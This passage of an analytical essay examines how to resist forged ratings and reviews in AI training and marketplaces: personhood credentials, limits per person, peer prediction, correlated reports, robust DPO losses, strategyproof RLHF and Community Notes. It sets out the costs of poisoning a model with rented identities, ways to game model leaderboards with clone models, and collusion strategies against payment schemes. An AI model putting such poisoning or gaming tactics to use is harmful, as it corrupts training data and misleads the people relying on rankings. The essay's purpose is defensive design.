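Suppose a forger needs 100 false records, the number of poisoned ratings that was enough to make a model favour fake financial news in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues. If a service allows *k* records per person, he has to rent 100/*k* people:

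| Rule | Identities needed | At Indonesian wages | At Russian wages | At Idena's median reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free accounts, no limit per person | 100 free accounts | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One record per person | 100 people | $18 | $55 | $1,400 |
| Ten records per person | 10 people | $1.80 | $5.45 | $140 |

The table covers only the cost of the identities, for people who already have credentials. It leaves out the cost of writing the records and finding the people. A new Idena account needed four sessions, or about an hour's work, to reach full status, so building 100 accounts from scratch would cost $72 to $218 at local wages.

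The lowest of these prices are close to those for phone verification, where a hundred text-message codes for US numbers would cost about $26. A personhood credential is in principle a much stronger check, but its price depends on what the poorest or least informed person who can enrol will accept for it.

The kettle seller needs fifty reviews and breaks even at $4 a person, or $200 in total. If he can rent people for 55 cents each, he spends only $27.50. At $14 each, he would need $700 and would presumably give up.

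Unlike most accounts, a banned credential is hard to replace. If a marketplace bans someone's nullifier, that person can't return under a new name with the same credential. Adler and colleagues see this as a major benefit. The risk of a ban should also lead people who use the marketplace to charge more for renting out their credentials, but it won't matter to people who never shop there.

### How many records to allow

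With a strict limit, the developer loses a lot of honest data. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 honest raters, of whom 900 give two ratings each and 100 give fifty each, for a total of 6,800 ratings. Suppose also that a forger has rented 100 people.

| Limit per person | Honest ratings kept | False ratings | False share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 26% |
| None | 6,800 | As many as he likes | Up to nearly 100% |

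Raising the limit from one to ten nearly triples the honest data but multiplies the false data by ten, because the forger uses his full allowance and most people don't. A limit of one still leaves him with 100 ratings, which may be enough if the number of false examples affects the model more than their share of the data does.

The limit also has to apply to the right thing. If each person can post ten reviews but only one per product, 100 reviews of the leaky kettle still require 100 people. A business that fakes reviews for many sellers could still spread the cost of each person over ten clients, just as it can reuse phones to get round device attestation.

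### Checking that the person is there

Idena's operators could vote with stored keys without the account owners taking part. A service could prevent this by requiring a new face scan or puzzle for every record, so that a forger would need each person to take part every time.

That is a serious obstacle for someone relying on a script, but a small one for someone who can pay people to pass the checks. At the Indonesian and Russian wages above, a one-minute check would add between one and four cents per record. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people secretly lend their credentials to bots. Frequent checks also annoy honest users, who might tolerate one before signing a contract, but few would scan their face to rate a chatbot's reply.

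Coercion is harder to deal with, because the victim may be present and pass every check. One idea from research on electronic voting is to give people decoy credentials. The victim hands over a decoy, which appears to work, but the system ignores its votes. Decoys could also undermine renting credentials, since a forger wouldn't know whether the one he paid for was real.

They would suit training feedback better than reviews, because a forger can see whether his review appears on the page and changes the average, but not whether a company used a particular thumbs-up. The victim also needs time alone with the issuer to receive both kinds of credential, which an operator who manages the enrolment may not allow.

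None of this touches the customer who uses her own credential and leaves five stars because the seller gave her $10.

### Who gets left out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. If a marketplace counted only reviews from people with document-based credentials, it would lose most of what these groups know about its products. An AI agent trained on those reviews would learn less about these groups' needs.

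Adler and colleagues suggest using several kinds of evidence, providing fallback procedures and keeping credentials optional for basic services. They argue that doing nothing can exclude people too, since services overrun by bots may start to distrust all strangers or demand full legal identification.

Optional credentials work well for reading a website or opening an account, but they are harder to use for ratings. If the marketplace gives full weight to reviews without credentials, forgers will skip the credential, and if it ignores those reviews, the credential is effectively required. Showing the two groups of ratings separately would at least let readers and agents see the difference.

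### Privacy and irises

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. Many privacy and civil liberties groups object to biometric systems. Adler and colleagues report that regulators in several places have investigated or restricted World, although some later lifted the restrictions.

World defends itself by saying that it keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts the scans so that it can't read them. In a March 2026 white paper, it also argues that its system reduces surveillance, because a site that can check for a real person has less need to watch how its visitors behave. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* summarises the argument. The argument has some merit, since the tests that catch AI in online surveys record how people type, and a credential could make some of that monitoring unnecessary.

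A biometric system must keep some record of each person to recognise them when they return. Encryption can limit who can read that record, and splitting it between organisations can make misuse harder, but anyone who enrols still has to trust the organisations not to ever combine what they hold.

In *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people about these systems and found that participants were generally wary of unknown risks. Yet their suggestions included regular biometric checks and government supervision of issuers. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

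### Who controls the list

An issuer can refuse people, cancel their credentials or create false ones for itself. False credentials are a particular problem because they would let the issuer carry out the Sybil attacks the scheme is meant to stop. Because the proofs hide which credential someone is using, a marketplace couldn't tell if the issuer had invented 10,000 of its reviewers. Auditors could inspect the enrolment process, but they couldn't tell how many people on the issuer's list were real from its length alone.

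In its white paper, World answers the charge of central control by arguing that, without proof that accounts belong to people, influence goes to whoever can afford the most bots. Biometric Update is unconvinced, and thinks the company talks about giving people control while trying to build one system for the whole world. World's point about bots is a good argument for personhood credentials, but it doesn't show that one company should issue them.

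According to the same article, Phil Windley, a writer on digital identity, wants states to endorse people's digital identities under public rules. This would give people a clearer way to appeal when something went wrong. But it would help little under a hostile government, which Adler and colleagues warn could suppress dissent by limiting access to credentials.

They prefer to have many issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that nobody depends on a single company or state. But this loosens the limit. If a marketplace accepts five issuers and cannot match their lists, one person can review the same kettle five times, and a forger needs only 20 people for his 100 records.

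### Why AI agents are harder to count

All these schemes depend on facts about human bodies. A person has one pair of irises and can attend only one event at a time. An AI agent is software, and its owner can copy it in seconds.

A registry that identifies agents by their private keys would count 1,000 copies of an agent as 1,000 agents if each copy created its own key, but as one agent if they all shared a key. It isn't obvious which count is right, because the copies may start out identical and then do different work for different people, and a single model can act as two agents with different instructions. Device attestation could show that agents were running on separate machines, but one machine can run many agents and one owner can rent many machines.

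Existing registries mostly don't address this problem. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards for agents on Ethereum and describes one that lets agents register themselves and go through several layers of checks. Those checks may show that an agent is safe to deal with, but they don't ensure that it is unique. Only two of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final form.

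The practical alternative is to count the people behind the agents. The social network Moltbook had roughly 88 agents per owner, so allowing one vote per owner would have cut the maximum number of votes by almost 99%.

World launched a test version of a tool for this, AgentKit, on 17 March 2026. A person with a World ID can authorise an agent to use it, and the agent then presents proof that a verified person is behind it. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that the tool works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports that World says it launched the tool because websites that block automated visitors to keep out malicious bots also turn away agents trying, for example, to book a table for someone.

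According to the newsletter Wyde, the proofs link all of a person's agents to that person without revealing who the person is, so a site could limit ratings per human. If someone runs 88 agents, the site can count their votes as one. UC Today reports that the identity company Okta is building a similar product and plans to support World ID.

Limiting each person to one identity is probably the best available way to stop one person from voting through a thousand agents. It doesn't show that the person knows what the agent is doing, and someone can use a rented World ID to back an agent as easily as to post a false review. It also fits companies poorly. A firm with 10,000 agents might have many employees who could each authorise some of them, or one who authorises them all, and the number of authorisers doesn't measure how many independent opinions the firm has.

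Even if each honest person has only one agent, the ratings may not be independent. If a thousand people let Claude Sonnet 4 shop for them, a registry could confirm that the agents have a thousand separate owners, but the agents could all share the bias towards the top row that Allouah and colleagues found.

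## Weighing reports that nobody can check

A personhood credential can show that fifty different people reviewed a kettle. Some of them may still have lied, clicked without thinking or taken $10 to give it five stars. The marketplace can't check each review in person, but it can compare the reviews with one another, then decide how much to pay for each or how much weight to give it.

### Paying raters for agreement

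Peer prediction scores a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. The simplest version would pay two raters whenever they agree about an item, but they could earn the full reward by calling every item good.

Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It scores the two together so that an honest answer earns the highest expected score when other people are honest too. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that this guarantee requires a very large number of people to judge each item. A later version works with small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum score by giving the same answer.

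Their own method needs only two raters per item and no predictions. When two raters have judged the same item, each receives

reward = agreement on that item − agreement on unrelated items

The first term is 1 if the two raters' verdicts match and 0 if they don't. For the second term, the method takes an item that only the first rater judged and another that only the second judged, and checks whether those verdicts match. Because the items are unrelated, this measures how often the raters would agree regardless of what they were judging.

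Suppose half the items are good and each of two raters judges correctly 80% of the time. On a shared item, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. On unrelated items, each says "good" half the time, so they agree 50% of the time. The average reward for honesty is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on shared items | Agreement on unrelated items | Average reward |
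|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One judges honestly, the other tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One judges honestly, the other reports the opposite of what they think | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both follow a hidden even split of the items | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If raters are correct with probability *p* and a share *g* of the items are good, the honest reward is

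2(2*p* − 1)² × *g*(1 − *g*)

Honest raters earn less when nearly all the items are alike. If 95% of kettles are sound, they earn only 0.034 per kettle. The platform can multiply every reward by a constant to cover the effort of judging properly, but here the constant would have to be about five times as large as before.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when all the other raters work hard and report honestly, a rater can't gain by doing anything else. No other stable pattern of behaviour pays more, provided that raters can't tell the items apart before examining them. Even a small chance of being paired with a rater who is always honest stops universal laziness from being stable, and the platform doesn't need to know who the honest raters are.

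In the last row of the table, raters *can* tell the items apart. If they all call even-numbered products good and odd-numbered ones bad, they agree on every shared item but on only half of the unrelated ones. Without examining any products, they earn 0.50, nearly three times the honest reward.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters can't collude because they don't know who their partners are. This anonymity helps when few raters collude, because a colluder paired with an honest rater earns nothing on average. But if a share *q* of raters follow the split, each colluder averages 0.50*q* and each honest rater 0.18(1 − *q*), so colluders earn more once *q* passes about 26%. The threshold is lower if judging honestly takes effort.

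The method also assumes that each item has a right answer that careful raters usually see. But some buyers may have needs so different that the products most people find good are bad for them. When one of these buyers is paired with someone from the majority, they lose 0.18 on average by being honest and gain 0.18 by saying what the majority would say, so the method can reward them for hiding what they think. It doesn't reduce the weight of anyone's verdict, because Dasgupta and Ghosh leave the combining of verdicts to others.

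### Many reports from one source

Raters can fall into a hidden split unintentionally. If two people paste each product page into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they will usually agree, and the method will reward them whether or not the chatbot is right. Many shopping agents built on one model raise the same problem.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows why software can't in general solve it by reading the reports. Suppose a kettle is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and two reports, each 70% reliable, both call it faulty. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of a fault is 70%. If the two are independent, it is

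0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

The reports may be worded identically in both cases. Any rule based only on the reports would then give the same answer in both, and that answer would be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

Reports that share a source can still add something, because a second reader may catch what the first one missed. In Bara's model, *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ contain as much information as

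*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. With ρ at zero, every report counts in full. With ρ at 1, they count as one report however many there are. In between, the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

Bara tested this by having a small language model read invented memos about companies' revenues and estimate the total. The memos were slightly wrong, and the model also made mistakes in reading them. When the model read the same memo repeatedly, its reading mistakes had a correlation of about 0.72. Including the error in the memo itself raises ρ to about 0.81, so 32 reports on one memo were worth roughly 1.2 independent ones.

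A method that treated all 32 reports as independent was far too confident. Its 95% ranges contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, the ranges contained it 93% of the time. For a method given which reports shared a memo and how strongly their errors were correlated, the figure stayed between 94% and 95% throughout. These were synthetic documents, and the correlations will differ for other models and tasks, but treating correlated reports as independent should still produce overconfidence.

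One common shortcut is to merge reports that read alike. Bara varied the wording of the explanations separately from their sources and found that the filter's decisions depended mostly on wording. At the chosen setting, it merged 62% of pairs from different sources with similar wording and failed to merge 85% of pairs from the same source with different wording. Such a filter can undercount honest minorities. If ten wheelchair users each report that a shop's lift is broken, they will probably use much the same words, and the filter could count them as one person. A forger can easily use a language model to write ten copies of a report in different styles.

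Counting by true source would do the opposite and protect a lone witness from being outweighed by 32 copies of somebody else's claim. But it requires knowing the sources, and people may lie about them. Once independent evidence counts for more, anyone repeating a shared source has a reason to hide it. Signed provenance can show that two reports came from the same file, but not that two reports with no recorded link are independent. Bara treats truthful declaration as an open problem. One suggestion is for reporters to commit to their sources cryptographically and prove, without naming them, that they don't overlap. This could help a journalist with two confidential informants.

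### Ignoring extremes

Other methods assume that some reports are false and are designed to limit the damage. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as fewer than half of all ratings are fake. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, so it withstands fakes up to that share at either end.

The median and the trimmed mean can both discard the most useful information. Suppose 90 buyers give a kettle five stars and ten give it one star because the handle broke. The plain average is 4.6. The median is 5, and so is the average after trimming 10% from each end. Ten fake one-star reviews from a rival would produce the same ratings, so neither formula can distinguish the two cases. A shop that uses either method should show the number of one-star reviews next to the score.

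Developers can do something similar in training by choosing a loss that tolerates wrong labels. If the developer assumes that a share ε of the labels are the wrong way round, the DPO loss changes from −log σ(*m*) to

−log[(1 − ε)σ(*m*) + εσ(−*m*)]

As before, *m* is higher the more training has favoured the reply marked as chosen. Suppose thousands of other ratings have already trained the model against this reply, so that *m* is −5. Under the ordinary loss, this label pushes *m* up with a strength of 0.99. With ε at 0.1, the strength is only 0.05. This weakens the label equally whether it was forged or came from an honest rater who disagrees with almost everyone.

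The protection also depends on other ratings that contradict the forged ones. At the start of training *m* is 0, and the new loss weakens the push only from 0.5 to 0.4. It would therefore do little to stop a forger who rates answers on a subject that nobody else has rated, as in the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues.

### Labellers who exaggerate

These losses treat wrong labels as accidents, but a labeller may mislabel on purpose to get the model he wants. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether training can remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model he likes better by misreporting his preferences.

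One of their examples has two labellers and two possible outcomes. Suppose the first labeller cares only about a chatbot's accuracy and the second only about its warmth.

| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot B | 0.75 | 0 |

A is worth 0.5 to each labeller, and B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both report honestly, training picks A, because its total is 1 and B's is 0.75. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes accuracy, his reported value for A falls to zero, A's total drops to 0.5, and training picks B. He gains 0.25 and the other labeller loses 0.5.

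Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can remove almost all the benefit of one existing method, however many honest labellers there are. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeller can gain by misreporting, will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two options fixed in advance.

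They therefore propose a compromise. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median across labellers for each feature, such as accuracy or warmth. It then picks the behaviour that would do best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With *d* features and *n* labelled pairs per person, the two guarantees are roughly

gain from lying ≤ √(*d*/*n*)

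loss of average satisfaction ≤ √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

This leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the labelled pairs cover what the model might do. Quadrupling the number of pairs each person labels halves the possible gain from lying. Adding labellers shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second. With four times as many labellers, each would have to label 16 times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing.

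These proofs apply to a simplified setting in which each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and the model can produce any combination of those features within set limits. A real chatbot can't produce every combination, since an answer can't be both very brief and very thorough.

The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose one labeller in ten has a severe allergy and values ingredient warnings at +10, while the other nine find them mildly annoying, at −0.5. The average is +0.55, so averaging keeps the warnings. The median is −0.5, so using the median drops them. The guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as more labellers join, which won't happen when preferences are this lopsided. But a method that gave more weight to the +10 would also give more weight to anyone who falsely reported feeling that strongly.

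### Safeguards for model rankings

Sites that rank language models by popular vote face forged votes and skewed prompts. A developer can also raise its model's rank without casting any votes, by entering copies of a weak model that its own model beats more reliably than rival models do. Fleisig and colleagues found that ten copies could raise a model by up to 15 places.

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to the wins of weak models. The site would first rank the models by head-to-head results, then count a win by the top model as 1, by the second as 1/2, and by the tenth as 1/10. This cut the largest rise from 15 places to eight. The average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change limits the extreme cases but not the ordinary ones. They haven't yet tested it against forged votes. It could also hurt people with unusual needs, because a model that serves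 them well but ranks low overall gets little credit for winning their votes.

To counter skewed prompts, they suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and weighting each group equally. Ten thousand extra votes on Hungarian prompts would then affect only the Hungarian part of the score. Unlike most safeguards, this gives minorities more influence, but it also makes small groups attractive targets. If 40 languages count equally, the 100 honest voters in a small language decide 2.5% of the score, and a forger needs only to outvote them. The site also has to guess the right groups in advance, since Fleisig and colleagues got similar rises by favouring prompts that involved creativity or maths.

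The remaining suggestions concern the voters. The site could require people to log in and verify themselves, stop them from skipping most comparisons, and look for accounts whose votes nearly always help one model. Forgers can avoid the last check by voting honestly most of the time or sharing the work among many people. The check might also flag honest voters, such as a Hungarian speaker who prefers the one model that writes good Hungarian.

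### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, takes a different approach to factions. Users write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that X, then called Twitter, developed to decide which notes everyone should see. It models each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

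rating ≈ *μ* + *i*<sub>rater</sub> + *i*<sub>note</sub> + *f*<sub>rater</sub> × *f*<sub>note</sub>

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*<sub>rater</sub> is how generous the rater is, and the two *f* terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm estimates these viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on people's politics. *i*<sub>note</sub> is the approval that viewpoint and generosity can't explain, and the site shows the note if this score is at least 0.40.

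Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. Everyone in the first group likes a partisan note, and everyone in the second dislikes it. A second note appeals to 70% of each group. Suppose also that the baseline is 0.17, which is about what the algorithm finds on X's data, and that the raters are of average generosity.

| | Share who found it helpful | *f*<sub>note</sub> | *i*<sub>note</sub> | Shown? |
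|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Partisan note | 80% | −0.5 | 0.33 | No |
| Note with support on both sides | 70% | 0 | 0.53 | Yes |

The real algorithm also penalises large scores, five times as heavily for *i* terms as for *f* terms, so it attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the rule in surveys of the site's users. People who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple 84% majority, the figure was 22%. That survey covered only 38 notes. In a later survey, which covered 46, the figure for the algorithm was 26%. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. This is good evidence that the notes influence readers, and moderate evidence that the rule chooses better notes than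 a majority vote does.

The rule also rejects many good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes when every user rated every note. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it usually missed 40% or more. They cite other research showing that X displayed only 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours.

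A hostile minority can make this much worse. When 20% of simulated raters marked down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm suppressed almost all of them, but not the other side's. In a polarised population, 5% could be nearly enough. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, though a group focused on one topic might need fewer.

To exclude bad raters, the algorithm drops anyone whose early ratings match the provisional outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Once enough raters are dishonest, they help decide that outcome, and the filter stops catching them. The filter can also drop honest raters who are often in the minority. In the original version, this and related filters removed about half of all raters.

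The rule is fairer to the smaller of two political camps than a majority vote would be, since a note generally needs support from both. But a true note may never appear if one camp reliably rejects it. The algorithm also places everyone on a single line between two viewpoints, so it can easily miss a minority defined by disability, language or income.

An AI developer could apply the same rule to thumbs ratings and favour replies that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. This should reduce the reward for political pandering. It would reduce the reward for flattery much less, because people on both sides like having their business plans praised.
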